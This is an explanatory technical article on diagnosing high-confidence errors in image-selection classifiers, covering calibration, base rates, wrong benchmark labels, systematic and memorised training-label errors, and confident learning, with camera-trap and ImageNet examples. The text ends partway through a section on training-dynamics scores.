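# Diagnosing confident errors in image-selection models: mislabelled training data, adversarial inputs and preprocessing artifacts

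## Image-selection models and their confident errors

An image-selection model is a computer vision model whose scores determine which images a system picks from a larger pool. The system may show the chosen images to users, keep them, flag them or pass them to a person, and it usually does nothing further with the rest. Content moderation, medical screening and wildlife monitoring can all work this way. Errors at middling scores are fairly easy to plan for, since a reviewer can check the doubtful cases. A confident error is a wrong decision that the model scored above a stated high threshold, and it tends to escape review because of that high score.

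Analysts usually test three explanations for a confident error. The training data may have contained wrong labels. Someone may have altered the image to make the model misjudge it. Or the deployed system may decode, resize or rescale images differently from the training system, so that the model receives different pixel values for the same photograph. Each explanation has a different remedy. But models also make confident errors when none of these problems is present, sometimes in large numbers, so an analyst needs to know roughly how many to expect before looking for a cause.

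### From image file to decision

Google's *SpeciesNet*, a model in daily use, sorts photographs from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the field. It has run on Wildlife Insights, an online platform for such photographs, since 2019. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report that it was trained on more than 65 million images and has 2,498 output categories. On camera-trap projects that Google had held out of training, it detected 99.4% of the images that contained animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. At those rates, 100,000 animal photographs would yield roughly 4,500 wrong species names. These are the developer's own figures, and they do not separate high scores from low ones, so they do not show how many of the wrong names were confident errors. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and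 colleagues (2024) found that small animals remain difficult and that accuracy drops in ecosystems absent from the training data.

Software first decodes the compressed photograph into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A separate model, MegaDetector, then draws boxes around any animals, people or vehicles, and the default version of SpeciesNet crops the photograph to the top-ranked box. Van Lunteren's *Inference script for SPECIESNET-v4-0-1-A-v1 (SpeciesNet classifier)* gives the code for the remaining steps in a slightly later version. The script converts the crop to red, green and blue if it is in another format, resizes it to 480 by 480 pixels and divides every value by 255 to give values between 0 and 1. When cropping, it drops fractions of a pixel instead of rounding, to match Google's own processing. The classifier receives only the resulting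 array of 691,200 numbers, so it has no other information about what happened to the photograph beforehand.

From this array the classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each of its 2,498 categories. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for category $i$ and $p_i$ is its softmax score. For example, if a model with three categories gives a photograph logits of 9 for "deer", 4 for "elk" and 2 for "blank" (no animal), the softmax scores are 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave these scores unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The most important difference is the logit margin, which is a category's logit minus the highest logit of any other category. For "deer" it is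 5.

Two images with the same top softmax score can have different margins between their two highest logits. With 2,498 categories, a top score of 0.99 can mean a margin of 4.6, if one rival category takes nearly all of the remaining 0.01, or 12.4, if the remainder is spread evenly over the other 2,497. One image may therefore need a larger change than the other before another category ranks first.

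The last step turns scores into a decision. SpeciesNet does this with a set of rules, one of which counts a photograph as blank if "blank" scores above 0.99, whatever the detector found. At lower but still high "blank" scores, the rule also requires the detector to have very low confidence that an animal is present. Google designed the rules mainly to reduce the effort people spend reviewing collections, while recognising that missing an animal can be worse than misnaming one. If a photograph of a fox scores 0.995 for "blank", the system makes a confident error and filters it out with the empty frames, so a user looking for foxes may never open it.

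### Why a score of 0.99 need not mean 99% accuracy

A model's confidence in a decision is the score of the class it chose, normally the largest softmax score. Calibration is the agreement between that stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, use the standard formal definition, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if

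$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Among all decisions at 0.99, then, 99% should be right. In practice the analyst does not have $Y$, only a reference label (the label against which a decision counts as right or wrong), and reference labels are sometimes wrong themselves.

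The softmax formula does not enforce this property. It makes the scores add up to 1 for any image, even a photograph of a fox, which belongs in none of the three invented categories above. Training does not guarantee the property either. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the logit of the labelled class rises relative to the others, so training can lower the loss further by widening this gap even after the model classifies every training image correctly. Scores on the training images climb towards 1, and scores on new images tend to rise with them whether or not accuracy improves.

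How far confidence departs from accuracy varies enormously between models. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond accuracy*, trained five network designs on 368,786 cropped camera-trap images from DeepFaune, a mainly French wildlife-image project, and tested them on photographs from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. They used the expected calibration error, which sorts decisions into $M$ bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b_m$ by its share of the $N$ images:

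$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_m) - \text{conf}(b_m)\bigr|$$

On the Portuguese images, the best design, ConvNeXt, had an error of 2.37%, and the worst, the lightweight MobileNet, had 34.27%. Nearly all the models were overconfident to some degree. Even a model with a low average error can have a large gap between confidence and accuracy in the top bin, where selection happens, if that bin holds few images.

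The common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Analysts choose $T$ using labelled images that the model did not train on. With $T = 2$, the score for the invented deer photograph drops from 0.992 to 0.90. In the camera-trap study, a single temperature shared across the three regions cut the calibration error by 38% on average. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes, so a photograph that the model wrongly called a deer is still called a deer. However, it can lower that photograph's score below a fixed threshold, which sends it to a reviewer.

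Calibration also depends on both the model and the images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer models are underconfident on images like those they trained on, whereas older models were overconfident. ConvNeXt, the best-calibrated design on the Portuguese camera traps, had a calibration error of 0.094 on the standard ImageNet benchmark, compared with 0.038 for the less accurate Vision Transformer. When the images became blurred, noisy or otherwise unlike the training data, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, slightly in the newer models and sharply in the older ones. Temperature scaling could then make calibration worse. For EVA, one of the newer models, it increased the calibration error by 0.034 at the heaviest level of corruption.

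Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes between training and use, such as new hospital scanners and new camera-trap locations (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Methods that improved calibration after the change often worsened it on images like those used in training. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without specifying the images on which calibration was measured.

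Some newer systems state their confidence in words instead of using a softmax score, but stated confidence can also be unreliable. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, had an average calibration error of 0.421 in its stated confidence across thirteen visual reasoning benchmarks. Further training to improve calibration reduced the error to 0.098.

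Teams can also leave the scores as they are and set the threshold by experiment. *Improving the accuracy of automated labeling of specimen images datasets* found that raw scores are a poor guide to absolute accuracy, but that accuracy does rise with the score, so a suitable cut-off can be read from curves of accuracy against the share of rejected images. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports a case where setting thresholds by experiment helped little. The developers of a version of DeepFaune adapted to British wildlife chose thresholds on 4,626 validation images, then applied them to photographs from outside the training distribution. Accuracy went from 0.888 to 0.889. With the new thresholds, the model labelled fewer empty frames as animals but missed more real animals, and it still trailed the original DeepFaune by 2.6 percentage points. The developers attributed that gap to model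 errors that no choice of threshold would have fixed.

### How selection concentrates errors

Even a very accurate model can make many wrong selections if relevant images are rare. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 images, 1,000 are relevant. If a model selects 800 of the relevant images and 0.1% of the others, 999 of its 1,799 selections are wrong.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
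| Relevant | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not relevant | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,799 | 998,201 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,799 selected images, 999 (56%) are wrong. The model still classified 99.88% of the pool correctly, but a model that rejected every image would score slightly higher, at 99.9%, so overall accuracy is nearly useless here. In this example, every label is correct, nobody has tampered with the images, and the processing is the same as in training.

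These errors can also carry very high scores. Suppose the developers had checked the same model on a validation set in which half the images were relevant. It would again select 80% of the relevant images and 0.1% of the rest, and 99.9% of its selections would be right. A score of 0.999 for a selected image would be well calibrated on that set. In the deployed pool the model and its scores are the same, but relevant images are outnumbered 999 to 1, and only 44% of selections are right. In general, the odds that a selection is right are

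$$\frac{\text{share of relevant images selected}}{\text{share of irrelevant images selected}} \times \frac{\text{relevant images in the pool}}{\text{irrelevant images in the pool}}$$

which here gives 800 × 1/999, or about 0.8 to 1. An analyst who finds a surprising number of confident errors should do this sum first, because a change in how common the relevant images are can account for all of them.

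Burkard, Francazi and colleagues list the low prevalence of the species of interest among the persistent difficulties of camera-trap data. Downey's *Don't discard that pangolin* describes a survey with 100 videos of other species and 100 blank videos for every pangolin video. In that setting, classifiers can often remove 80% of the unwanted videos while losing 10–20% of the wanted ones. This spares the ecologist a great deal of viewing, but only about one in fifty of the remaining videos shows a pangolin.

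Some confident errors are to be expected at any score below 1. Of 10,000 decisions made at 0.99 by a perfectly calibrated model, about 100 will be wrong, and those 100 need no common cause. Bennette and colleagues therefore compare the number of errors found with the number that the scores imply:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_q (1 - \hat{p}_q)}$$

where $\hat{p}_q$ is the model's confidence on image $q$ and the sum runs over the images checked. They call this the standardised discovery ratio. A value near 1 means that the errors arrive at the rate the scores predict. If all 1,799 selections in the invented pool had scored 0.99, the scores would imply 18 errors, and the 999 found would give a ratio of about 56. On a random sample of sufficient size, a ratio reliably above 1 shows that the model is overconfident on that pool. It does not show why. And if someone went looking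 for errors in places where they seemed likely, a high ratio may partly reflect how good the search was.

One kind of error in the table is also much easier to find than the other. A reviewer using the results will find many of the 999 wrong selections in the ordinary course of work. The 200 relevant images that the model rejected sit among 998,201 rejections, and no one will see them without deliberately sampling the rejected images. A random sample of 5,000 rejections would contain one of them on average. Sampling more heavily at particular scores can help, but it will miss the images that the model rejected most confidently unless it also covers their scores. For this reason, most collections of known confident errors probably contain many wrong selections and few wrong rejections.

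The gap can affect later training. Birch and Morris write that photographs on Wildlife Insights with human-verified labels can become training data for later versions of SpeciesNet. If the software files a photograph of an animal as blank and nobody checks it, that photograph adds no correction to the training data.

### Placing the three explanations

When a model makes more confident errors than calibration and rarity would produce, it makes sense to look for a fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies faults by where the defect enters the pipeline. In the paper's notation, training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ small, and prediction computes $f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$ for a new image $x_{\text{test}}$. Data contamination is a defect in the training images $X_{\text{train}}$,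 their labels $Y_{\text{train}}$, or both. Model contamination is a defect in $\theta$, for instance when a bug resets trained weights to their starting values. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input $x_{\text{test}}$.

Wrong training labels, or label contamination, belong to the first class. A model can learn a false association from them, or it can learn to reproduce the wrong label for a particular image (a memorised label). Correcting the labels and retraining should remove the error.

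A preprocessing artifact is a change in the model's input caused by decoding, resizing, colour conversion or scaling of pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues classify a preprocessing mismatch as one form of test-time contamination. The deployed system introduces the fault while processing an intact file, so restoring the training-time processing should remove the error. A replay test runs the original file again through the steps used in training.

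An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the model misjudges it. The 2020 scheme does not include such inputs because it was designed for unintentional bugs. They too fit best under test-time contamination, since the training data and parameters may be sound. Here the alteration is usually in the file itself, so a replay test would reproduce it. Restoring the unaltered image, if a copy still exists, should remove the error.

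None of the three causes is a form of model contamination, which is worth ruling out early by confirming that the deployed weights are the ones the developers evaluated. The classes of bug can also overlap, and Adebayo and colleagues concede that their scheme may not neatly capture bugs with a combination of causes. For example, wrong labels might leave one image class with thin margins, and a small difference in resizing might be enough to push an image across the decision boundary.

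Each explanation can be tested by removing the suspected cause and checking whether the error disappears. The same test is run on control images, which are comparable images that the model judged correctly. A cause is supported when removing it corrects the errors more often than it changes decisions on the control images.

The controls are necessary because the errors are a biased sample, chosen because the model got them wrong. Any change can only leave an error in place or correct it, and some will be corrected by chance. Retraining is especially prone to this, since two training runs on identical data can disagree about individual images. A useful extra check is to retrain once with the labels unchanged and count how many errors still disappear.

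In another invented example, an analyst replays 200 confident errors and 200 controls. If the replay corrects 90 of the errors (45%) and changes the decision on 10 of the controls (5%), the processing is a well-supported cause. If it corrects 90 errors but changes the decision on 80 controls (40%), the replay is mostly changing decisions whether or not they were confident errors, and the five-point difference could easily be chance with groups of this size.

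Comparable controls should resemble the errors in logit margin, score, predicted class and where the images came from. Margin matters because an image with a small margin flips more readily than one with a large margin, whatever the disturbance. If the controls are all easy photographs with wide margins, almost any test will seem to confirm the explanation being tested. When there are more than two classes, a replay can change the decision without correcting it, for example by moving a fox from "blank" to "badger". Such a replay should not count in favour of the cause.

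The standard applies to a group of errors, which can have more than one cause. In the favourable version of the replay above, 110 of the 200 errors remained after the analyst restored the training-time processing. Those 110 still need an explanation, and the success with the other 90 is no evidence about what it is.

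## When the reference label is wrong

Analysts list an image as a confident error when the model's confident decision differs from the reference label, but sometimes the model is right and the label is wrong. Retraining or replaying can't explain an error the model didn't make, so the label is the first thing to check.

At high scores, even a small share of wrong labels can produce most of the apparent errors. In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model made 10,000 decisions at 0.99 and got about 100 wrong. If 3% of the reference labels are also wrong, at random, then about 297 of the 9,900 correct decisions will count as errors too. The analyst sees nearly 400 confident errors, about three quarters of them spurious. The standardised discovery ratio is then about 4, which makes a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident.

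A reference label is used only to score the model's predictions, so correcting a wrong one changes the error count but, unlike correcting a wrong training label, requires no retraining. Both kinds of label can be wrong for the same reason, though, because developers often label one pool of images and then split it into training and test sets. If the annotators regularly labelled coyotes as dogs, the model may learn to do the same, and its mistakes will then match the test labels and count as correct.

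### Wrong, incomplete and disputed labels

Much of the evidence on bad reference labels comes from the validation set of ImageNet, which has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from 1,000 classes. Its creators searched the web for each class name and asked people whether the results showed that class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, point out that a label can look plausible when an annotator considers it alone but much less plausible beside the alternatives. One photograph of a feather boa is wrongly labelled "quill", and one of a school bus is wrongly labelled "passenger car".

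Other labels are correct but incomplete. A photograph labelled "monitor" also shows a desk, a lamp, a mouse and a keyboard, yet a model that answers "desk" counts as wrong. Some pairs of classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", are practically the same.

Informed people also disagree about how to label some images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that a model called a bagel. Many disputes of this kind involve similar animal species.

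The analyst should replace a plainly wrong label with the correct one, and an incomplete label with a set of accepted answers. If an image is disputed, the analyst should record it as undecided and exclude it from both the errors and the controls. The selection rule can settle some cases in advance. For example, if a system should pick every photograph that contains a fox, a photograph of a fox and a deer is a correct selection whichever animal the annotator named.

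Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and that a third of the images have several valid labels. The annotators were not species experts, and the authors acknowledge that seeing suggestions from models may have influenced the annotators' choices.

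Relabelling teams can disagree even about which labels are plainly wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these new labels with the earlier set from Beyer and colleagues. At least one of the two teams rejected the original label on 9,858 images, but both rejected it on only 3,008 of them.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited six image datasets, three text datasets and one audio dataset. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they first used confident learning, a method that flags labels that a trained model's predictions contradict. Five paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items for the two largest datasets. Each worker saw the item beside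 examples of its labelled class and of the class the model predicted, in random order, and could choose either class, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the existing label alone, the item counted as a label error.

On average, about half of the flagged items (51%) turned out to be errors. The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%, with a range from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the doodles of QuickDraw. In ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the validation set. Those 2,916 are a mixture:

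| Majority verdict of the five workers | Images |
|---|---|
| The model's suggested label is right | 1,428 |
| Both labels are right | 597 |
| Neither label is right | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Fewer than half have a clear replacement label, and a fifth are disputes more than proven mistakes.

The 6% is a lower bound because the workers looked only at flagged images. Experts later examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels, which puts the total for the validation set closer to 20%. But for more than half of those problem images, both labels were right. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a single, clearly better label. The published figures of 6%, 12% and 20% differ largely because each team defined errors differently. Volkov's team, for example, counted an incomplete label as correct.

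The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, while the paid workers spent 5, yet the experts initially agreed on only 77% of the images. The extra time mattered most when neither the original label nor the model's suggestion was right. On the same flagged images, the workers accepted the model's suggestion 24.7% of the time and the experts 17.7%. In one case, the workers changed "tick" to "scorpion" for a photograph of a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion.

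### How many supposed mistakes reviewers overturn

For someone working through a list of errors, the more useful figure is the share that reviewers overturn. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 mistakes that a large model, ViT-3B, appeared to make on 20,000 ImageNet images. An earlier expert panel had given these images multiple accepted labels, so the easy corrections should already have been made. The five reviewers still overturned 298 of the 676 (44%), counting predictions they found unclear as well as ones they found correct.

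The share was similar for a second model, Greedy Soups, where the reviewers overturned 92 of 198 new predictions (82 were correct and 10 had problematic labels). On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, they overturned 47 of a sample of 100. All three figures may be somewhat high, because the reviewers could see the model's answer and its score. The review still left 378 real errors for ViT-3B, and the panel rated about 40% of them as obvious mistakes to anyone who knew the classes.

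None of these figures is specific to confident errors, but Guo's come closer. The reference label was wrong for 11.1% of the whole validation set, 28% of the images that one ordinary classifier got wrong, and 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the reference label, and 58% of those at the bottom had a wrong label. Confident errors resemble these low-ranked images in that a score above 0.99 for one class leaves less than 0.01 for the reference label. A single classifier's confident errors probably include a smaller share of wrong labels than the low-ranked images do, since one classifier makes more mistakes of its own than 66 have in common. Guo has not yet released the data behind these figures.

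Wrong labels can also be common in collections of difficult images. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP failed to classify correctly in any of 324 crops, and according to the labels of Volkov's team, 32% of its ImageNet photographs have no correct label. ImageNet-A also started from model failures, but people then selected clear photographs of single objects. In a blind check of 200 of its images, the annotator found the label wrong for 10% of those they could decide, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself.

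Most label errors in object-detection benchmarks are objects that annotators failed to mark. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four of these benchmarks in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. In the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a set of everyday scenes, they found 16,219 unmarked objects and only 254 labelled with the wrong class. Many of the unmarked objects were small. Counting only larger objects on which annotators largely agreed reduced the totals to 2,685 unmarked and 98 with the wrong class. If a system correctly selects a photograph because it contains a bicycle, but the annotator missed the bicycle, the selection looks like a confident error.

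Careful new labels can also need correction. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rechecked images where the answer from GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, differed from their new annotations. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to theirs.

### How to run a blind re-review

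People tend to confirm an answer that someone has already proposed. To measure this, Penquitt and colleagues collected annotations with and without a proposed class. The proposal clearly raised support for that class in some datasets, such as Pascal VOC, but had little or no effect in KITTI, a set of street scenes. An analyst cannot know beforehand which case applies, so the safe course is to hide the model's answer and score.

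Reviewers can choose from the full list of classes when there are only a handful, but with 1,000 classes they need a shorter list. That list has to include the model's answer, unmarked and in random order among other candidates. Beyer and colleagues showed their raters up to eight candidate labels at a time, including the original label, and asked whether each was present. When the team later scored the original labels as though they were a model's predictions, the labels were correct on 90.02% of the images that still had at least one label after the review. The two best single models scored slightly higher, at 90.54% and 90.55%.

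The analyst should also mix in high-scoring decisions that count as correct. Reviewers who know that every image is a supposed error have a reason to suspect every label. Including some images with known answers also lets the analyst measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

Guo used most of these safeguards in a small check. One volunteer judged 450 items without seeing any model's output. They included 20 repeats, to test consistency, and 30 images on which both earlier relabelling teams agreed. The volunteer called none of the correct labels wrong but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels that he or she decided, perhaps because the existing label was on display. A simple formula corrects for such slips:

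$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f_w}{1 - f_w - f_c}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of labels that the reviewer called wrong, $f_w$ is the share of correct labels the reviewer wrongly rejects and $f_c$ is the share of wrong labels the reviewer wrongly accepts. For the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from outside ImageNet, the volunteer called 41% of the labels wrong, and the correction raises this to 0.41 / (1 − 0.29), or about 57%. The corrected figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90% because the correction is based on only 14 known wrong labels, so a larger set of known answers would have been worth collecting.

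Several people should judge each image independently, and the analyst should keep every answer, including "unclear". Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 judgements per object and stored the proportions of answers as the label, so an object that 6 of 11 people call a van has a different label from one that all 11 call a van. Keeping the undecided images also gives a range for the share of wrong labels. Guo's volunteer could not decide on 57 of the 200 ImageNet-Hard images, so the share is 29% if all of those were correctly labelled and 57% if none were.

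### The errors that count as correct

Reviewing reference labels only where the model was marked wrong can raise its measured accuracy but never lower it. For example, suppose the same 10,000 decisions include 300 wrong reference labels, but this time the model reproduces the wrong label on 100 of those images and names the true class on the other 200.

| | Model really right | Model really wrong | Total |
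|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as correct | 9,600 | 100 | 9,700 |
| Counts as an error | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Measured accuracy is 97%. A perfect review of the 300 apparent errors would overturn 200 of them and raise the figure to 99%. But the true figure is 98%, because 100 of the decisions counted as correct are also errors.

Real models show a much larger gap. Kisel and colleagues scored EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, on 31,250 images. It was right on 90.13% by the old labels and 90.04% by the new ones, but on only 84.37% by both. Reviewing only its errors would have added the 5.67% that were right only by the new labels, raising its accuracy to about 95.8%. Full relabelling also removes the 5.76% that were right only by the old labels, which brings accuracy back down to 90.04%. The 95.8% is somewhat inflated because the team accepted any answer on the 4.3% of images with no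 valid class. However, Volkov and colleagues excluded such images from the complete validation set and still found that full relabelling raised the same model's accuracy by only 0.05 points.

The objection is therefore right about accuracy. It has less force against using a review to clean up a list of errors, which is meant to keep the analyst from looking for the cause of a mistake the model did not make. The analyst still needs to check some of the decisions counted as correct, because the control images come from them. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 such decisions would contain about 10 hidden errors, which scales up to roughly 100 in all. Chance alone could put that estimate anywhere between about 50 and 180.

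Wrong reference labels can also give a first hint about the training data. On the 1,428 ImageNet images with a clear replacement label, Northcutt and colleagues found that NASNet-Large, the model that agreed most with the original labels, gave the original, wrong label 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller ResNet-18. A model that repeats the annotators' mistakes on images it has never seen may have learned them from wrong training labels, or its developers may have chosen its settings by its score on the same faulty validation labels. The audit could not distinguish between these explanations.

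## Mislabelled training data and how it is detected

Wrong training labels are common, but most of them do not cause confident errors. A model learns from many images, so a few wrong labels among many right ones tend to lower its scores without changing its answers. Confident errors usually arise when wrong labels dominate among images of one kind, or when the model has memorised the wrong label of an image almost identical to the one it later misjudges. Wrong labels do the most harm when they dominate, but the standard methods for finding them are also weakest then.

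### How many wrong labels it takes

Take a model that sorts photographs into "animal" and "no animal". For photographs of one particular kind, let $p$ be the probability that a photograph really shows an animal, and let $r$ be the flip rate, the probability that its label is wrong. A photograph can have the label "animal" because it shows an animal and the label is right, or because it shows none and the label is wrong. Adding these two probabilities gives

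$$(1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = r + (1-2r)\,p$$

Averaged over many such photographs, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's score for "animal" equals the share of them that carry that label. A model that fits the noisy labels therefore gives a score of about $r + (1-2r)p$. For photographs that almost certainly show an animal ($p = 0.99$), the score falls as follows:

| Flip rate | Score for "animal" |
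|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.21 |
| 96% | 0.05 |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the model still gives the right answer, but with a score of 0.79 instead of 0.99. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would miss many animals but would not make confident errors about them. The wrong class scores higher only when more than half of the labels are wrong, and the score for "animal" doesn't fall to 0.05 until the flip rate reaches about 96%. For the wrong class to score 0.99, every label would have to be wrong.

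Scattered errors affect the ranking even less when there are more classes. If 60% of the labels in a ten-class set are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the true class still ranks first by a wide margin, with 40% of the labels against under 7% for each of the others.

The flip rate in the formula is the rate among images like the one in question, which can be very different from the rate in the whole training set. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of label noise: completely random, dependent on the true class, and dependent on the image itself. Completely random noise has the same rate everywhere, so it would have to mislabel nearly the whole dataset to reach 96% for any one kind of image. Noise that depends on the class or the image can reach 96% for one kind and leave the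 rest almost clean.

### Systematic mislabelling

Suppose a team collects 100,000 photographs from roadside cameras and uses a script that labels a frame "animal" whenever something in it moved. In 1,000 of the frames, the only moving thing is a car. These mislabelled frames are just 1% of the data, but they include every car. The trained model will label new photographs of cars "animal", with scores about as high as it gives to deer. If the same script labelled the test set, the test will count these errors as correct.

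A real case comes from RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories that researchers use to test document classifiers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that 494 of the pages contain the phrase "image not available", a placeholder for a missing document. These pages belong in none of the 16 categories, but 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set, including 11 that had a different label. Since 76% of the placeholder pages are labelled "advertisement", the formula would suggest scores nearer 0.76 than 0.99, but the audit gives only the predicted categories, not the scores.

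Most systematic errors are less complete than this. The same audit found better categories for 3,878 pages labelled "letter", and 84% of those pages were memos. These misfiled memos are only about one in eight of the memos in the collection, so a typical memo should still get a fairly high score for "memo". Confident errors become likely only if the misfiled memos look alike. If they share a letterhead, for instance, nearly all memos with that letterhead might be labelled "letter", making the flip rate for that kind of page close to 100%.

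### Memorised labels

The formula assumes that a model averages over the labels of similar images. But a large network trained for long enough can fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process on CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the predictions of a model called ViT-S differed from 39.5% of the labels in a sample, close to the share that was wrong. After 40 epochs, they differed from only 0.6%, because the model had learned to reproduce nearly all the wrong labels.

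A model that has memorised a wrong label may well repeat it with a high score if it later receives the same image or a near-copy in use. Larson and Leach found that at least 35% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, counting both repeat scans of the same page and copies of the same form with different entries. The share was 82% for product specifications and 2% for file folders.

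An analyst can check for this with fairly little work by searching the training set for near-copies of each confident error and reading their labels. Perceptual hashing, the usual tool for finding duplicates, gives similar images similar codes, but two scans of one page can differ enough to get different codes. Larson and Leach instead used the image model CLIP to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared each pair by matching points in the two images and passages in the two texts. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, every match the procedure reported was a real duplicate, and it found 83% of the duplicates.

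Memorised labels can also cause mistakes on many images other than near-copies. When Li and colleagues gave about 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, ViT-S classified 90.6% of new images correctly after 40 epochs. Retraining it without the images that their detection method flagged raised this to 98.1%. The scattered errors had caused many mistakes that the formula would not predict. The study reports accuracy but not the scores of the wrong predictions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes were confident errors. The formula is not a good reason to dismiss scattered label errors when a model was trained long past the point where accuracy on new images stopped improving.

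### Confident learning

Confident learning, the method behind the 2021 audit of ten test sets, flags labels that a model's predictions contradict. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) first score each training image with a model that did not train on it, because a model trained on the image might have memorised its label. They split the data into four parts, train a model on three and score the fourth, and repeat until every part has been scored.

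Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the average score for that class among the images that carry its label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i = j} \hat{p}_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the given label of image $i$, $n_j$ is the number of images labelled $j$, and $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ for class $j$. Separate thresholds are useful because a model is often more confident about some classes than others.

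An image's likely class is the one whose threshold its score reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, the method takes the class with the highest score, and if it reaches none, the method leaves the image out of the count. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", and three images all have the label "fox":

| Image | Score for "fox" | Score for "dog" | Likely class | Outcome |
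|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | fox | label accepted |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | label flagged |
| C | 0.35 | 0.65 | none | not counted |

A simpler rule that flagged every disagreement between the label and the highest score would also flag image C. Confident learning does not, because 0.65 is below the model's average dog score for images labelled "dog".

The method then counts the images for each combination of given label and likely class. Suppose that, of 1,000 images labelled "fox", 700 are likely foxes, 100 are likely dogs and 200 have no likely class. Scaling the 800 counted images up to 1,000 gives an estimate of 125 dogs labelled "fox". The analyst can review the 100 likely dogs or, in another version of the method, the 125 images with the lowest scores for "fox".

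Northcutt and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if three conditions hold. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class. The model's scores must be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold. Images that truly belong to a class must be more likely to get its label than images from any other class.

The car script breaks the first condition, because the chance of a wrong label varies within the class "no animal", from 100% for cars to zero for everything else. Any three parts of the data used for training contain cars labelled "animal", so the model gives the cars in the fourth part high scores for "animal" too. Their likely class then matches their given label, so the method flags none of them. Splitting the data protects against memorising individual labels, but it doesn't help when the same mistake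 appears in every part.

### Scores from the course of training

Confident learning needs several extra training runs. Other methods record how the model scores each image during a single run, and they rely on the pattern that CIFAR-10N showed: a network usually learns what most images of a class have in common before it fits the exceptions. One such method, the area under the margin, averages the logit margin of the given label over $T$ points in training:

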